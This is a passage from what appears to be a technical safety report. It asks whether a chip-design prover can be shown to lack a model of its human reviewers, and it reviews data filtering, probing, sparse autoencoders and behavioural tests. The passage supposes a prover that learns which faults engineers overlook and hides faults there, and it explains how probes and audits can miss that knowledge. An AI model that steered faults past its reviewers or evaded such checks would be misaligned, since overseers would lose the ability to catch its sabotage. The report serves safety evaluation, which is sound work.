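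Kumar and Garrabrant thought that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. But the system that generates the data may itself have learned from people. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied an effect that other researchers had discovered. A language model told to love a certain animal writes sequences of three-digit numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, sometimes names the same animal as its favourite.

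The effect was fragile. It occurred with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the network and leaves the original weights unchanged, but it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on whether the test repeated the standing instructions from training. In one series, the model mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers with those instructions and 13% without them, compared with 9% before any fine-tuning.

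This effect is unlikely to occur in the prover, because it is trained from scratch and has no existing preference for the numbers to bring out. The experiments still show that reading a set of files is not enough to establish that they carry no trace of their source. If a language model trained on human writing produced the prover's training proofs, that model's habits of exposition are part of X. Proofs produced by a simple search program would carry far less human influence.

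### Removing medicine from a language model

The closest experimental evidence on how ignorant a model can be made by restricting its training data comes from models trained on ordinary text with one subject missing. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They trained language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights from scratch on educational web pages, trying to remove the medical content while keeping neighbouring subjects such as biology.

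In one version, a classifier identified medical documents and the researchers removed them entirely. In another, it identified individual medical tokens, the words and word fragments a language model processes. The researchers replaced each one with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict it.

The main measure of the result was loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. The reported "slowdown" is an estimate of how many times more computation a filtered model took to train than an unfiltered model that is equally bad at predicting medical articles. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. With both kinds of filtering, the slowdown was smaller in smaller models.

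A 7,000-fold slowdown means that, on medical text, the filtered model was about as good as a very small unfiltered one. Catching up with an unfiltered model of its own size would probably take more than 7,000 times as much training on the same filtered data, because filtered models improve more slowly. The figure is an extrapolation. The models span about two orders of magnitude in computation, and a factor of 7,000 is nearly four, so the equivalent unfiltered model is smaller than any in the series and the researchers had to extend a fitted line to reach it.

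The loss reflected what the models could do. The filtered models with 1.8 billion weights scored at about chance on two sets of medical examination questions, while their results in subjects far from medicine hardly changed.

The filtered models' predictions of medical text still improved with scale, which is a problem for a safety case. This improvement is compatible with a growing slowdown. Suppose, as an invented example, that the loss on the removed subject is C^(−0.10) without filtering and C^(−0.05) with it, where C is the amount of computation. Both losses fall as C grows, but a filtered model needs C² computation to match the loss that an unfiltered model reaches with C.

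| Computation | Loss without filtering | Loss with filtering | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 10-fold |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 100-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1,000-fold |

An inability argument needs the system to stay below a fixed level of ability, so it depends on the third column. The filtered system in the second row is already as good as the unfiltered one in the first. The slowdown in the last column makes filtering look more and more effective, but it only measures how much filtering has delayed an ability. The company can't use it to determine whether the ability is still too weak to be dangerous.

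Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a great deal from the few examples the filter misses, or from material it finds with a search tool while working.

### When the labels are wrong

Some examples slip through the filter. The best token classifier disagreed with the researchers' reference labels about 11% of the time. When the researchers deliberately flipped some of its decisions, even a small increase in errors made the filtering much less effective. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Setting the classifier to remove anything remotely suspect can compensate for missed examples, but it also makes the model worse at everything else.

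A more accurate classifier would not solve the whole problem. The classifier detects text that contains medical knowledge, but the aim is to remove text that improves medical ability, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the two can differ. For the prover, they differ almost completely. A clock circuit with a surviving fault contains no statement about reviewers, so a classifier that detects information about people would let it through.

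Knowledge localization is an alternative that tolerates missed labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Examples labelled "unwanted" change only the reserved part, while unlabelled examples can change any weights. They switch the reserved part off for some examples known to be safe, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The method works because the reserved part soon specialises, and unlabelled examples of the unwanted subject then mostly change that part as well.

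The researchers tested this method on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the part of the network reserved for Spanish, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network, whereas all of it would have with ordinary filtering. The leaked share fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. In a larger test, the method removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia more thoroughly than filtering did at the same level of general knowledge, but it slowed training by about 6%. That model was still small, at 254 million weights, and the researchers measured only loss, not what the models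 could do.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combine filtering with active suppression. They remove medical documents from the training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they use some of the removed documents to adjust the weights to make medical text harder to predict. They then fine-tune the model on medical articles until it predicts them as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. A model with about a billion weights needed 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, roughly the length of a novel, after document filtering alone. It needed 230,000 tokens after token filtering and about 2.1 million with suppression.

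A large slowdown is not very reassuring when training on one novel's worth of text can undo the filtering, at least as measured by loss. Part of the recovery may just be adaptation to the style of medical articles. But the model had also trained on a lot of biology, and had presumably already learned much of what it needed.

Unlike filtering, localization and suppression train the network on the unwanted subject. This puts information about the subject into X, so the inequality gives no protection. The company would have to collect material about people, train the prover on it and then argue that nothing usable remained. That may be worthwhile for a developer who cannot avoid human text, but with the prover, the company would lose the main advantage of restricting the data.

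### Paris without the word "Paris"

Even a perfect filter removes only what somebody has written down, and a network may be able to infer the rest. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now several generations old. The researchers gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned the models on about 5,000 statements for each city. The statements gave only distances and compass directions between the coded city and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked which city a code name stood for, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer 56% of the time on average, without being allowed to reason in writing. It identified City 50337 as Paris and could also answer questions about the country and its food.

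The distances to three known cities are generally enough to fix a location on a globe, so the fine-tuning data contained the location of City 50337, but not the name Paris or anything about France or its food. The model had learned all that in its original training and only had to connect the new code name with Paris.

Later work on the mechanism supports this reading. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated several such experiments on Google's Gemma 3 and compared its activations before and after fine-tuning. In many cases, fine-tuning had done little more than add a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the activations, which steered the model towards a general concept. They got similar results by training such a list directly. They suggest that the original model already represents the concept and that fine-tuning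 merely finds it. The city task is one of their weaker cases, since fine-tuning every layer of Gemma failed to reproduce the effect and fine-tuning a single layer reproduced it only in part.

If they are right, the Paris result is weak evidence against the prover's ignorance, because the prover has no concept of an engineer that training could draw out. Similar findings have the same limitation. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions a model that began to behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century after training on bird names from that period, but the model had surely read about the nineteenth century before. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots and then showed it samples of their answers in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025). GPT-4o could reliably name only the chatbot that always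 answered in German.

Another of Treutlein and colleagues' tasks is more worrying for the company because it requires much less background knowledge. They fine-tuned models on the results of individual coin flips. Some models saw flips of a coin that landed heads 70% of the time, and others saw flips of one that landed heads 80% of the time. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no single example reveals which coin it is. In 22 of 24 cases, the probabilities GPT-3.5 assigned after training showed which coin it had trained on.

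A prover could learn from many separate reports that the engineers accept one layout 80% of the time and another 70%, just as it could learn a coin's bias from reports of individual flips. That is enough for steering. The prover would need data on outcomes to learn these rates, which is another reason to keep the engineers' decisions out of the training data.

Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake, because realistic cases would be much more complex. They also found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both. Their assessment was about the models of that time, so a company building a prover today cannot rely on it.

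### From medicine to psychology

Rathi and Radford's filtered models had little medical knowledge, but their training data could still have included a great deal about people. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine largely on the topics in medical examinations, and explicitly left psychology, psychiatry and mental illness out of it. When they asked one filtered model how adults get botulism, its answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

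Nobody could draw up a comparable list for psychology. A textbook on memory would belong on it, but so would a novel, a customer complaint or an apology in a programmer's comment, because they also show how people think. A filter that caught all of this would leave little ordinary text. This favours building the dataset from technical material alone over starting with the web and removing whatever shows how people think. It also means that the 7,000-fold figure does not belong in the company's safety case, because it describes a different operation on a different kind of data.

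Psychology may also be easier to reconstruct than medicine. Much of medicine consists of particular facts, such as which drug treats which infection, that cannot be deduced from other subjects. A manipulator also needs some particular facts, such as the habits of a specific team, but a capable reasoner could deduce some general human traits whatever its training data.

A network can still recognise a subject that was filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford trained small classifiers on their models' activations. The classifiers could distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, but in small filtered models they were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suspect that the filtered models had learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which requires no medical knowledge. A prover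 might likewise detect that a specification contains something its training never explained, such as a warning light that has no effect on the rest of the circuit, without recognising that somebody is meant to see it.

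## Probing the system's internals for a model of people

Rathi and Radford trained small classifiers, called probes, on their models' activations. Probes are the usual tool for checking whether a network holds a particular fact. They suit the prover because they read its activations directly, so it does not have to answer questions about engineers.

### How a linear probe works

A network computes in stages called layers, each of which passes a list of activations to the next. Suppose a layer of the prover produces 512 activations, h₁ to h₅₁₂, when it works on a design. A linear probe multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

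P(the fact is true) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂h₅₁₂ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any total into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only the probe's weights w and constant b, not the network. The activations are a point in 512-dimensional space, and the probe measures how far that point lies in the direction w. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful classifier could learn to compute the fact itself, so its success would reveal little about the network.

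The company would proceed in six steps.

1. It chooses a fact about people, such as whether the engineers missed a fault in a given design.
2. It collects old designs with known faults, labels each one "caught" or "missed", runs them through the prover and saves the activations from every layer.
3. It trains a probe on most of these designs.
4. It trains a second probe on a network with the same structure but random weights, which has learned nothing.
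5. It tests both probes on designs from other projects, because near-copies of the training designs would inflate the scores.
6. If the prover's score is clearly higher, the company intervenes. It adds a multiple of w to the activations while the prover is working and checks whether the output changes.

Without the last step, the company would know that it can read something from the activations, but not whether the prover uses it.

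### A chess network that estimates its players' strength

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, carried out all of these steps on a network trained only to predict the next character in transcripts of 16 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. The transcripts contained only the moves, without the rules, a board or the players' ratings. The network still learned to make legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes could identify what was on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a network with random weights.

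Karvonen then trained a probe to estimate White's Elo rating, the standard measure of a chess player's strength, from the activations between turns 25 and 35. The average error was 150 points, compared with 215 on a random network. This difference is hard to interpret because most of the games had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle of that range is seldom far off. He therefore gave the probe the easier task of distinguishing players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on the random network.

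To test whether the network used this information, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak players, which gave him a direction for skill. He added this direction to the activations, or subtracted it, while the network played 5,000 games against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. The table gives the network's win rates, counting a draw as half a win.

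| Start of the game | Skill direction subtracted | No intervention | Skill direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

The probe's own direction worked almost as well, raising the win rate after random moves to 42.2%. Karvonen suggests that the network plays badly after random moves because it is predicting how a game between weak players would continue. In support, his probe classified 99.4% of games with random moves as low-skill. Adding the skill direction makes the network continue as if the players were better.

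The network thus learned a small model of people from a narrow domain, because people had produced the data. The players' strength helps predict their next move, so training rewarded the network for estimating it. A prover trained on chip designs drawn by people might estimate the designer's experience for the same reason. Training on proofs from a search program would not reward such an estimate.

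The random openings also suggest that this model of people contains little. Nobody had chosen those 20 moves, yet the network placed them on the same scale as human play. It seems to track how good the moves have been so far, which it can do without representing a player. The model is also about the people who wrote the data, whereas the company is worried about the people who read the prover's output. A network could learn a lot about designers without learning anything about reviewers.

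### What AlphaZero has in common with chess players

A probe can also find human-looking concepts in a system trained without any human data. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examined whether AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, had arrived at concepts that human players use, such as king safety or piece mobility. An older version of Stockfish computes scores for many of these concepts, and the researchers programmed 116 more. They trained linear probes to predict the scores from AlphaZero's activations on positions from human games.

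They used two controls, a probe on the raw board position to see what the network's computation had added, and a probe for random numbers to check that the method could not predict arbitrary values. Many concepts were easier to read from the inner layers than from the board. Once AlphaZero had completed 64,000 of its million training steps, probes from the tenth layer onwards explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position.

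AlphaZero learned without human games, so it must have found these concepts in chess itself. Any strong player needs to notice an exposed king, so sharing such concepts with humans is not evidence of knowledge about them. If a probe finds that the prover divides a circuit into small blocks, as engineers do, the prover may have learned this from people, who do it because their attention is limited, or small blocks may be easier for it to verify.

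A system can even anticipate an opponent without a model of people. McGrath and colleagues could tell from AlphaZero's activations whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. But AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, and the rules determine what an opponent can do next.

The probe's target must therefore be a fact about people, meaning one that could have been different without changing the technical problem. An exposed king would be just as dangerous if no human had ever played chess, but there would be no human ratings to estimate. For the prover, "this fault is hard to find with an automatic test" is a fact about circuits, while "the engineers missed this fault" is partly a fact about engineers.

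### When the probe learns about people from its labels

Even with a suitable target, a high probe score doesn't prove that the prover has a model of the engineers. Suppose the engineers tend to miss faults in clock circuits. The prover has to represent which parts of a chip are clock circuits to design them. A probe trained on the labels "caught" and "missed" will find the direction for clock circuits and predict the engineers' misses quite well. But the probe got its information about the engineers from the labels, and the prover may have had no information about them.

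Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, raised this problem for language models. Probes could identify parts of speech from a model's activations, but it was unclear whether the model had represented grammar or the probe had learned it. Their remedy was a control task. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. The model could not have represented these labels, so a probe could predict them only by memorising which label belonged to which word. They defined

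selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8% on the same tasks, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the second probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about the language model, because that probe can memorise almost anything. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still recommends this comparison.

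The company could give each type of block in its chips a random label and test how well the probe learns these labels. This would expose a probe that memorises block types one by one. It would not solve the problem with clock circuits, because "the engineers miss faults in clock circuits" is a simpler rule than a random list, and even a highly selective probe could learn it from the real labels.

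Another approach is to measure how much effort a probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who knows all the labels and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits a first block of labels without compressing them. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, since a label that the probe expects takes few bits to send. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total length of the message is

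L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations),

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on blocks 1 to i gives to the next block. If the activations represent the fact plainly, the probe learns it from a few examples and the message is short.

This measure can be right where accuracy is misleading. In the lowest layer of one language model, a probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on parts of speech (93.7%). But sending the random labels took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the parts of speech. The measure also separated trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. In another layer, accuracy on parts of speech was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for a largely random one, but sending the labels took 192 kilobits with the trained network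 and 294 with the largely random one.

Random networks are a hard baseline to beat. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that a sufficiently wide random network mixes its inputs in so many ways that a linear probe can read almost any smooth function of them. In a simulation with two hidden quantities, a random network about 100 units wide already allowed nearly perfect readings. They suggest reversing the test to measure how much of the variation in the activations the fact explains. The figure was about 99% for one trained network and about 20% for a random one. A high value can strengthen a positive finding, but a low value should not reassure the company, because a fact that explains 1% of the variation could still determine where the prover puts a fault.

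It also helps to know what a classifier could do without the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this the floor. It is the score obtainable from a simple description of the input, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The share of the available room that the network's activations account for is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For the prover, the description could list the type and size of each block. If a classifier given only this list predicts the engineers' misses as well as the probe does, the probe has revealed nothing about the prover.

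Garg also re-examined probes for whether a statement is true, and the results suggest a better test for the clock-circuit problem. The probes were trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger. In that set, the wording alone predicted the answer at least 97% of the time, so high accuracy there was little evidence that the probes detected truth. But the same probes classified Spanish-to-English translations with 97% accuracy, while a classifier trained on the wording of the number statements did no better than chance. The company could likewise train its probe on faults in memory circuits and test it on faults in radio circuits. A direction that only marks one type of block should fail on the radio circuits, while a direction for "reviewers overlook this" should still work. However, a direction for some other property that the overlooked faults share, such as being in a large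 block, might also work.

### Probes for the traits of a language model's users

Language models learn from human writing and talk to people, so one would expect them to contain models of people. That makes them a good test of how convincing a probe's evidence about people can be. In 2024, Chen and colleagues published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Meta's Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy.

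Garg trained a classifier on word and word-fragment counts from the same conversations, without using the model's activations. It scored 92% to 98%. Language models had played the users, and the text they wrote revealed the trait. The classifier did worse when it was trained on conversations written by one model and tested on another's, so it had partly learned the first model's style. The published accuracies therefore cannot establish that Llama-2-Chat has a model of its users, although Garg's results do not show that it lacks one.

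More recent studies don't rely on probe accuracy alone. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) probes models for what a user intends by a message. It uses messages with matched wording but different intentions, and compares the probes with a classifier given only the words that occur in each message. It finds that models represent intentions more reliably than they act on them.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) reports a similar gap for gender. When a message ended with a name, a probe could classify the name as a man's or a woman's with at most 71.7% accuracy, and the name had no effect on the model's answers. Probes could detect gender-associated features of writing style with more than 96% accuracy in most layers, and these features did affect the answers.

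*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) edits a model's beliefs about its user as well as reading them. The method learns a compact representation of those beliefs, changes it, and puts it back into the model. Changing the user's inferred intent altered whether the model refused the same request. This is much better evidence of a working model of people than a high score on a probe.

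If intervening on the prover's knowledge has no effect on its output, the company should not conclude that the knowledge is harmless, because further training could lead the prover to use it. If the prover represents which faults its reviewers will miss but does not use this when designing a circuit, the company may have evidence of good conduct, but its claim that the prover is ignorant is false.

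### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

Even if all the company's probes score no better than the floor, as the company hoped, the prover could still contain the knowledge.

The company may have probed for the right fact with the wrong labels. Garg repeated earlier experiments on a network trained on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs, and a disc changes colour when the opponent encloses it. A linear probe was right 99% of the time when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. When the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", a linear probe was right only 74% of the time, which is worse than the 80% that a classifier achieved by tracking who had placed each disc and ignoring every change of colour. From that result alone, one might have concluded that the network did not follow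 the game, although it represented nearly the whole board relative to the player about to move.

The company may also have looked in the wrong layer. Probes read the difference in piece counts well from AlphaZero's early layers, but much less well from later ones. McGrath and colleagues think the network either used this information and then discarded it or encoded it in a more complicated way. In Karvonen's chess network, by contrast, the players' strength was easiest to read from the final layer. The company therefore has to probe every layer.

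A more complicated encoding can defeat a linear probe in any layer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a way to state the problem. They measure how much an observer can learn when it may use only a certain family V of prediction methods:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise about Y that any method in V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest after seeing X. The difference between them is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible method, and the information a linear probe can use if V contains only linear probes. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes, a highly non-linear encoding can contain a lot of information but very little that a linear probe can use.

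Suppose the engineers' decisions have 0.72 bits of uncertainty, as before, and the best linear probe on the prover's activations reduces this to 0.69 (these numbers are invented). The usable information is then 0.03 bits, which is below the company's limit of 0.05. A non-linear probe might reduce the uncertainty to 0.62, which would raise the usable information to 0.10 bits and exceed the limit. Linear probes are not enough, because the prover's later layers are non-linear and could use information that a linear probe misses. But a more powerful probe can also learn more from its labels, so the company would have to count only the information that the activations add to a simple description of the design.

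McGrath and colleagues say that there is no clear score at which a concept counts as present. The company does not need one if it has decided in advance how many bits of usable information are too many.

The test may also be too small. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied probes for social bias, where a failed probe can mean either an unbiased model or a weak test. They consider a case in which only a fraction α of the examples carry any sign of the trait. If n is the number of test examples, even the best possible probe cannot reliably do better than chance when α is below about

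α* = 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n).

The number s is the distance between the two groups of activations, measured in units of the spread within each group. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on the rates of false alarms and missed findings the tester will accept. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a missed finding, they add up to about 2.49.

If s is 1 and one design in ten contains anything relevant to the engineers' attention, the company needs about 2,600 labelled designs for the test. If only one in a hundred does, the company needs about 260,000. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that the activations form two bell-shaped clusters of the same shape. Hai and Li recommend that an auditor with too few examples report that the test was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased. A chip company that has reviewed a few hundred designs would often have to report that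 its test was underpowered too.

### Features nobody thought to look for

All of these probes need a label that somebody has thought of, which is a serious limitation for a system that may not categorize the world as people do. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found that AlphaZero's games contain features that do not appear in human games. Anything the prover has learned about its reviewers may likewise have no human name.

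A sparse autoencoder is a way to search for features without choosing them first. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations h from a large collection of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + … + b.

Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients f, and the size penalty pushes most of them to zero. Researchers hope that each direction will then correspond to one recognisable feature of the input.

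Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tested this on networks that play chess and Othello, where researchers can specify many of the features a good method should find. Some directions responded to a knight on a particular square, and others to a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. Many reflected only surface details of the transcript. To measure success, the researchers listed board features, found the direction that best detected each one, and averaged the scores. They acknowledge that the result depends on their preconceptions, because the list contains only the features they thought of.

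For the prover, an autoencoder might produce thousands of unnamed directions. The company could check which ones respond to faults that the engineers missed, but it would again need labels, and directions for clock circuits would rank near the top. It could instead ask experts to explain each direction in technical terms and investigate any they cannot explain. But an unexplained direction may still be about circuits, just as AlphaZero's unfamiliar features were about chess. A direction that experts explain too easily is more dangerous, because they might label it "large, regular layout" when the prover uses it to predict what reviewers will skim.

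### Positive controls

The company also uses a positive control, a system known to have the knowledge in question, to check that its probes can detect that knowledge. Medical laboratories do the same after a negative result by running the test on a sample known to contain the infection. A positive control guards against false negatives, while the controls described so far guard against false positives.

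Karvonen's chess networks are a convenient first test of the company's methods, because he has published both the networks and the data. If the company's analysts cannot recover the players' strength from these networks, their failure to find a model of people in the prover would be little evidence that it lacks one. But success would show only that their methods work on a small network and a fairly simple fact.

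A better control would resemble the prover. The company could train several copies of the prover on the usual data with an added trace of a fictional reviewer who never inspects one corner of the chip. In some of the training designs, faults would remain only in that corner. The company would first confirm that a copy had learned the reviewer's habit, for instance by checking that it tends to put its own faults there. Then the company would give the analysts an unlabeled mix of these copies and untouched ones.

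The company could estimate how faint a habit its probes can detect by varying how many designs carry the trace. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the probes find the habit when 5% of the designs carry the trace but miss it at 1%, although the copy has learned it in both cases. If the probes then find nothing in the prover, that is evidence against knowledge as easy to detect as the 5% copy's, but not against fainter knowledge.

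The copies should pick up the planted habit through surviving faults, because a prover might pick up a real one that way. If the company trained the copies to predict the reviewer's decisions, they would probably represent the habit much more plainly than a prover that had learned it by accident, which would make the control too easy. Even a realistic control covers only the kinds of knowledge that someone thought to plant. The company would also have to repeat the control for a larger prover, which may encode the same habit differently.

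Positive controls of this kind test only for knowledge the system has stored, not for knowledge it could derive. Xu and colleagues emphasise that computation can create usable information without adding to the total, as when somebody decrypts a message. The prover could similarly deduce what a hurried reviewer is likely to skip. Until it does, its activations may contain nothing about reviewers, and even a perfect probe would find nothing. The company can run its probes while the prover works on long problems in which predicting a reviewer would help, but the result applies only to the reasoning that those problems provoke.

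## Testing behaviour, and why the result is only a lower bound

A behavioural test gives the prover a problem and scores its answer, so the test can detect both knowledge the prover has stored and knowledge it works out while solving the problem. In the company's proxy task, the testers ask the prover which old designs the engineers accepted. The prover has never encountered a human language, so the testers first need a way to ask it the question.

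### Asking a system that knows only mathematics

In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a small network, with about 10 million weights, only on arithmetic, using a million computer-generated equations. They then took experiments in which people had chosen between two gambles, and rewrote each gamble as the calculation a perfectly rational player would do. For example, a gamble that pays 100 half the time becomes 0.5 × 100. The network processed the expressions for both gambles and for the difference between them. The researchers then fitted a formula to predict how often people chose each gamble from the network's activations.

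The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each method explained on the largest set of gambles.

| Source of the prediction | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Answers that Meta's Llama 3 gave to the gambles in words | 14.2% |
| Formula fitted to an untrained copy of the arithmetic network | 21.0% |
| Difference in expected value | 31.6% |
| Prospect theory, a standard psychological model | 51.5% |
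| Formula fitted to Llama 3's activations | 66.2% |
| Formula fitted to the trained arithmetic network | 70.8% |
| Network trained directly on the human choices | 82.7% |

The formula's information about how people gamble came from the human choices, just as a probe's information about the engineers can come from the labels "caught" and "missed". The arithmetic network makes no forecast without the formula, so the forecasts do not show that the network itself contained information about how people gamble.

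Training on arithmetic did give the network distortions that resemble human ones. For example, it represents middling probabilities as more alike than they are, and the curve that best describes this has almost the same shape as the one psychologists have measured in people. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may depart from rational choice largely because they make errors in the underlying calculation, and that a network trained on the same calculation ends up with similar errors.

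If they are right, the prover might be able to use its own difficulties to predict its reviewers, without any data about the engineers. The parts of a circuit that it finds hardest to check may also be the parts that engineers skim. The evidence for such a resemblance does contain some human traces, because the researchers matched the numbers in the equations to those that occur in English phrases and British bank accounts. But a network trained on evenly spread random numbers did nearly as well, at 69.3%.

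Translating a question into mathematics can also make it harder to answer. When the researchers gave Llama 3 the gambles as equations instead of words, the share its activations explained fell only from 66.2% to 63.6% on the largest set, but from 55.7% to 34.8% on a smaller one. Llama 3 was trained on a great deal of text about people, so it can serve as a positive control. If a language model does much worse on the company's translated test than on the same test in words, the prover's failure on the translated test is weak evidence of inability.

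The testers could present acceptance to the prover as a property of circuits, so that it can answer questions about acceptance without a concept of an engineer. Its training data contain many statements that a circuit has some property, such as never drawing more than a certain current. The testers invent a property, P, which holds for exactly the designs that the engineers accepted. They then give the prover an old design and read off the probability it assigns to the statement that P holds.

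### Scoring against the base rate

The testers score the prover by its average surprise at what the engineers actually did:

score = −(1/T) Σₜ log₂ pₜ(actual decision),

where T is the number of decisions and pₜ is the probability the prover gave to the one the engineers made. At the earlier acceptance rate of 80%, a forecaster who answers "80%" every time scores 0.72 bits. The number of bits the prover removes is 0.72 minus its own score.

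This score penalizes overconfidence. For a forecast of 90%, the penalty is 0.15 bits if the engineers accept the design and 3.32 bits if they reject it. A prover that ranks the designs quite well could therefore score worse than the base rate, and the company would wrongly conclude that the prover could not predict the engineers' decisions at all. To prevent this, the testers use a separate batch of decisions to learn how to convert the prover's raw answers into realistic probabilities.

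The testers should also compare each forecast with the base rate for that type of design. Suppose half the designs are memory circuits, of which the engineers accept 95%, and half are radio circuits, of which they accept 65% (these numbers are invented). Measured against the overall rate of 80%, a prover that only recognises the type of circuit removes 0.112 bits, more than twice the limit of 0.05. But the customer decides which type the prover has to build, so this knowledge would not help it get a faulty design accepted.

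Suppose that with a plain prompt, containing only the design and the statement about P, the prover removes 0.01 bits by this measure. Sorting designs into two equal piles with acceptance rates of 85% and 75% would remove about as much.

### Centaur and the shortcuts it may use

Centaur is the best-known attempt to predict human behaviour across many settings. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it from a version of Llama with 70 billion weights (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They assembled a dataset called Psych-101 from 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 participants made over 10 million choices. They wrote out each participant's session as English text and fine-tuned Llama to predict the choices, holding out a tenth of the participants for testing.

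On those participants, Centaur's average surprise was 0.44 nats (units based on natural logarithms), compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. Fine-tuning therefore reduced surprise by 0.14 nats, or about 0.2 bits, per choice, which is four times the company's limit for an engineer's decision. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did better than Llama on experiments missing from its training data, including one that replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets.

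One test in Binz and colleagues is worth copying. In a set of economic games, Centaur predicted the responses of either people or an artificial player with matching statistics. It was right 64% of the time about people and 35% of the time about the artificial player, which suggests that it had learned something specific to people. The company could invent an artificial reviewer that accepts 80% of designs according to some arbitrary rule. If the prover predicts the engineers no better than it predicts this reviewer, its score probably reflects a general skill at finding patterns.

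Several critics doubt that Centaur has learned as much psychology as its scores suggest. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, attribute much of its advantage over specialised models to patterns in the order of people's choices. Centaur still beat those models when Xie and Zhu removed the task, but lost to them on some other tasks when the researchers removed people's earlier choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also suggests that hidden regularities in Psych-101 may contribute to Centaur's success.

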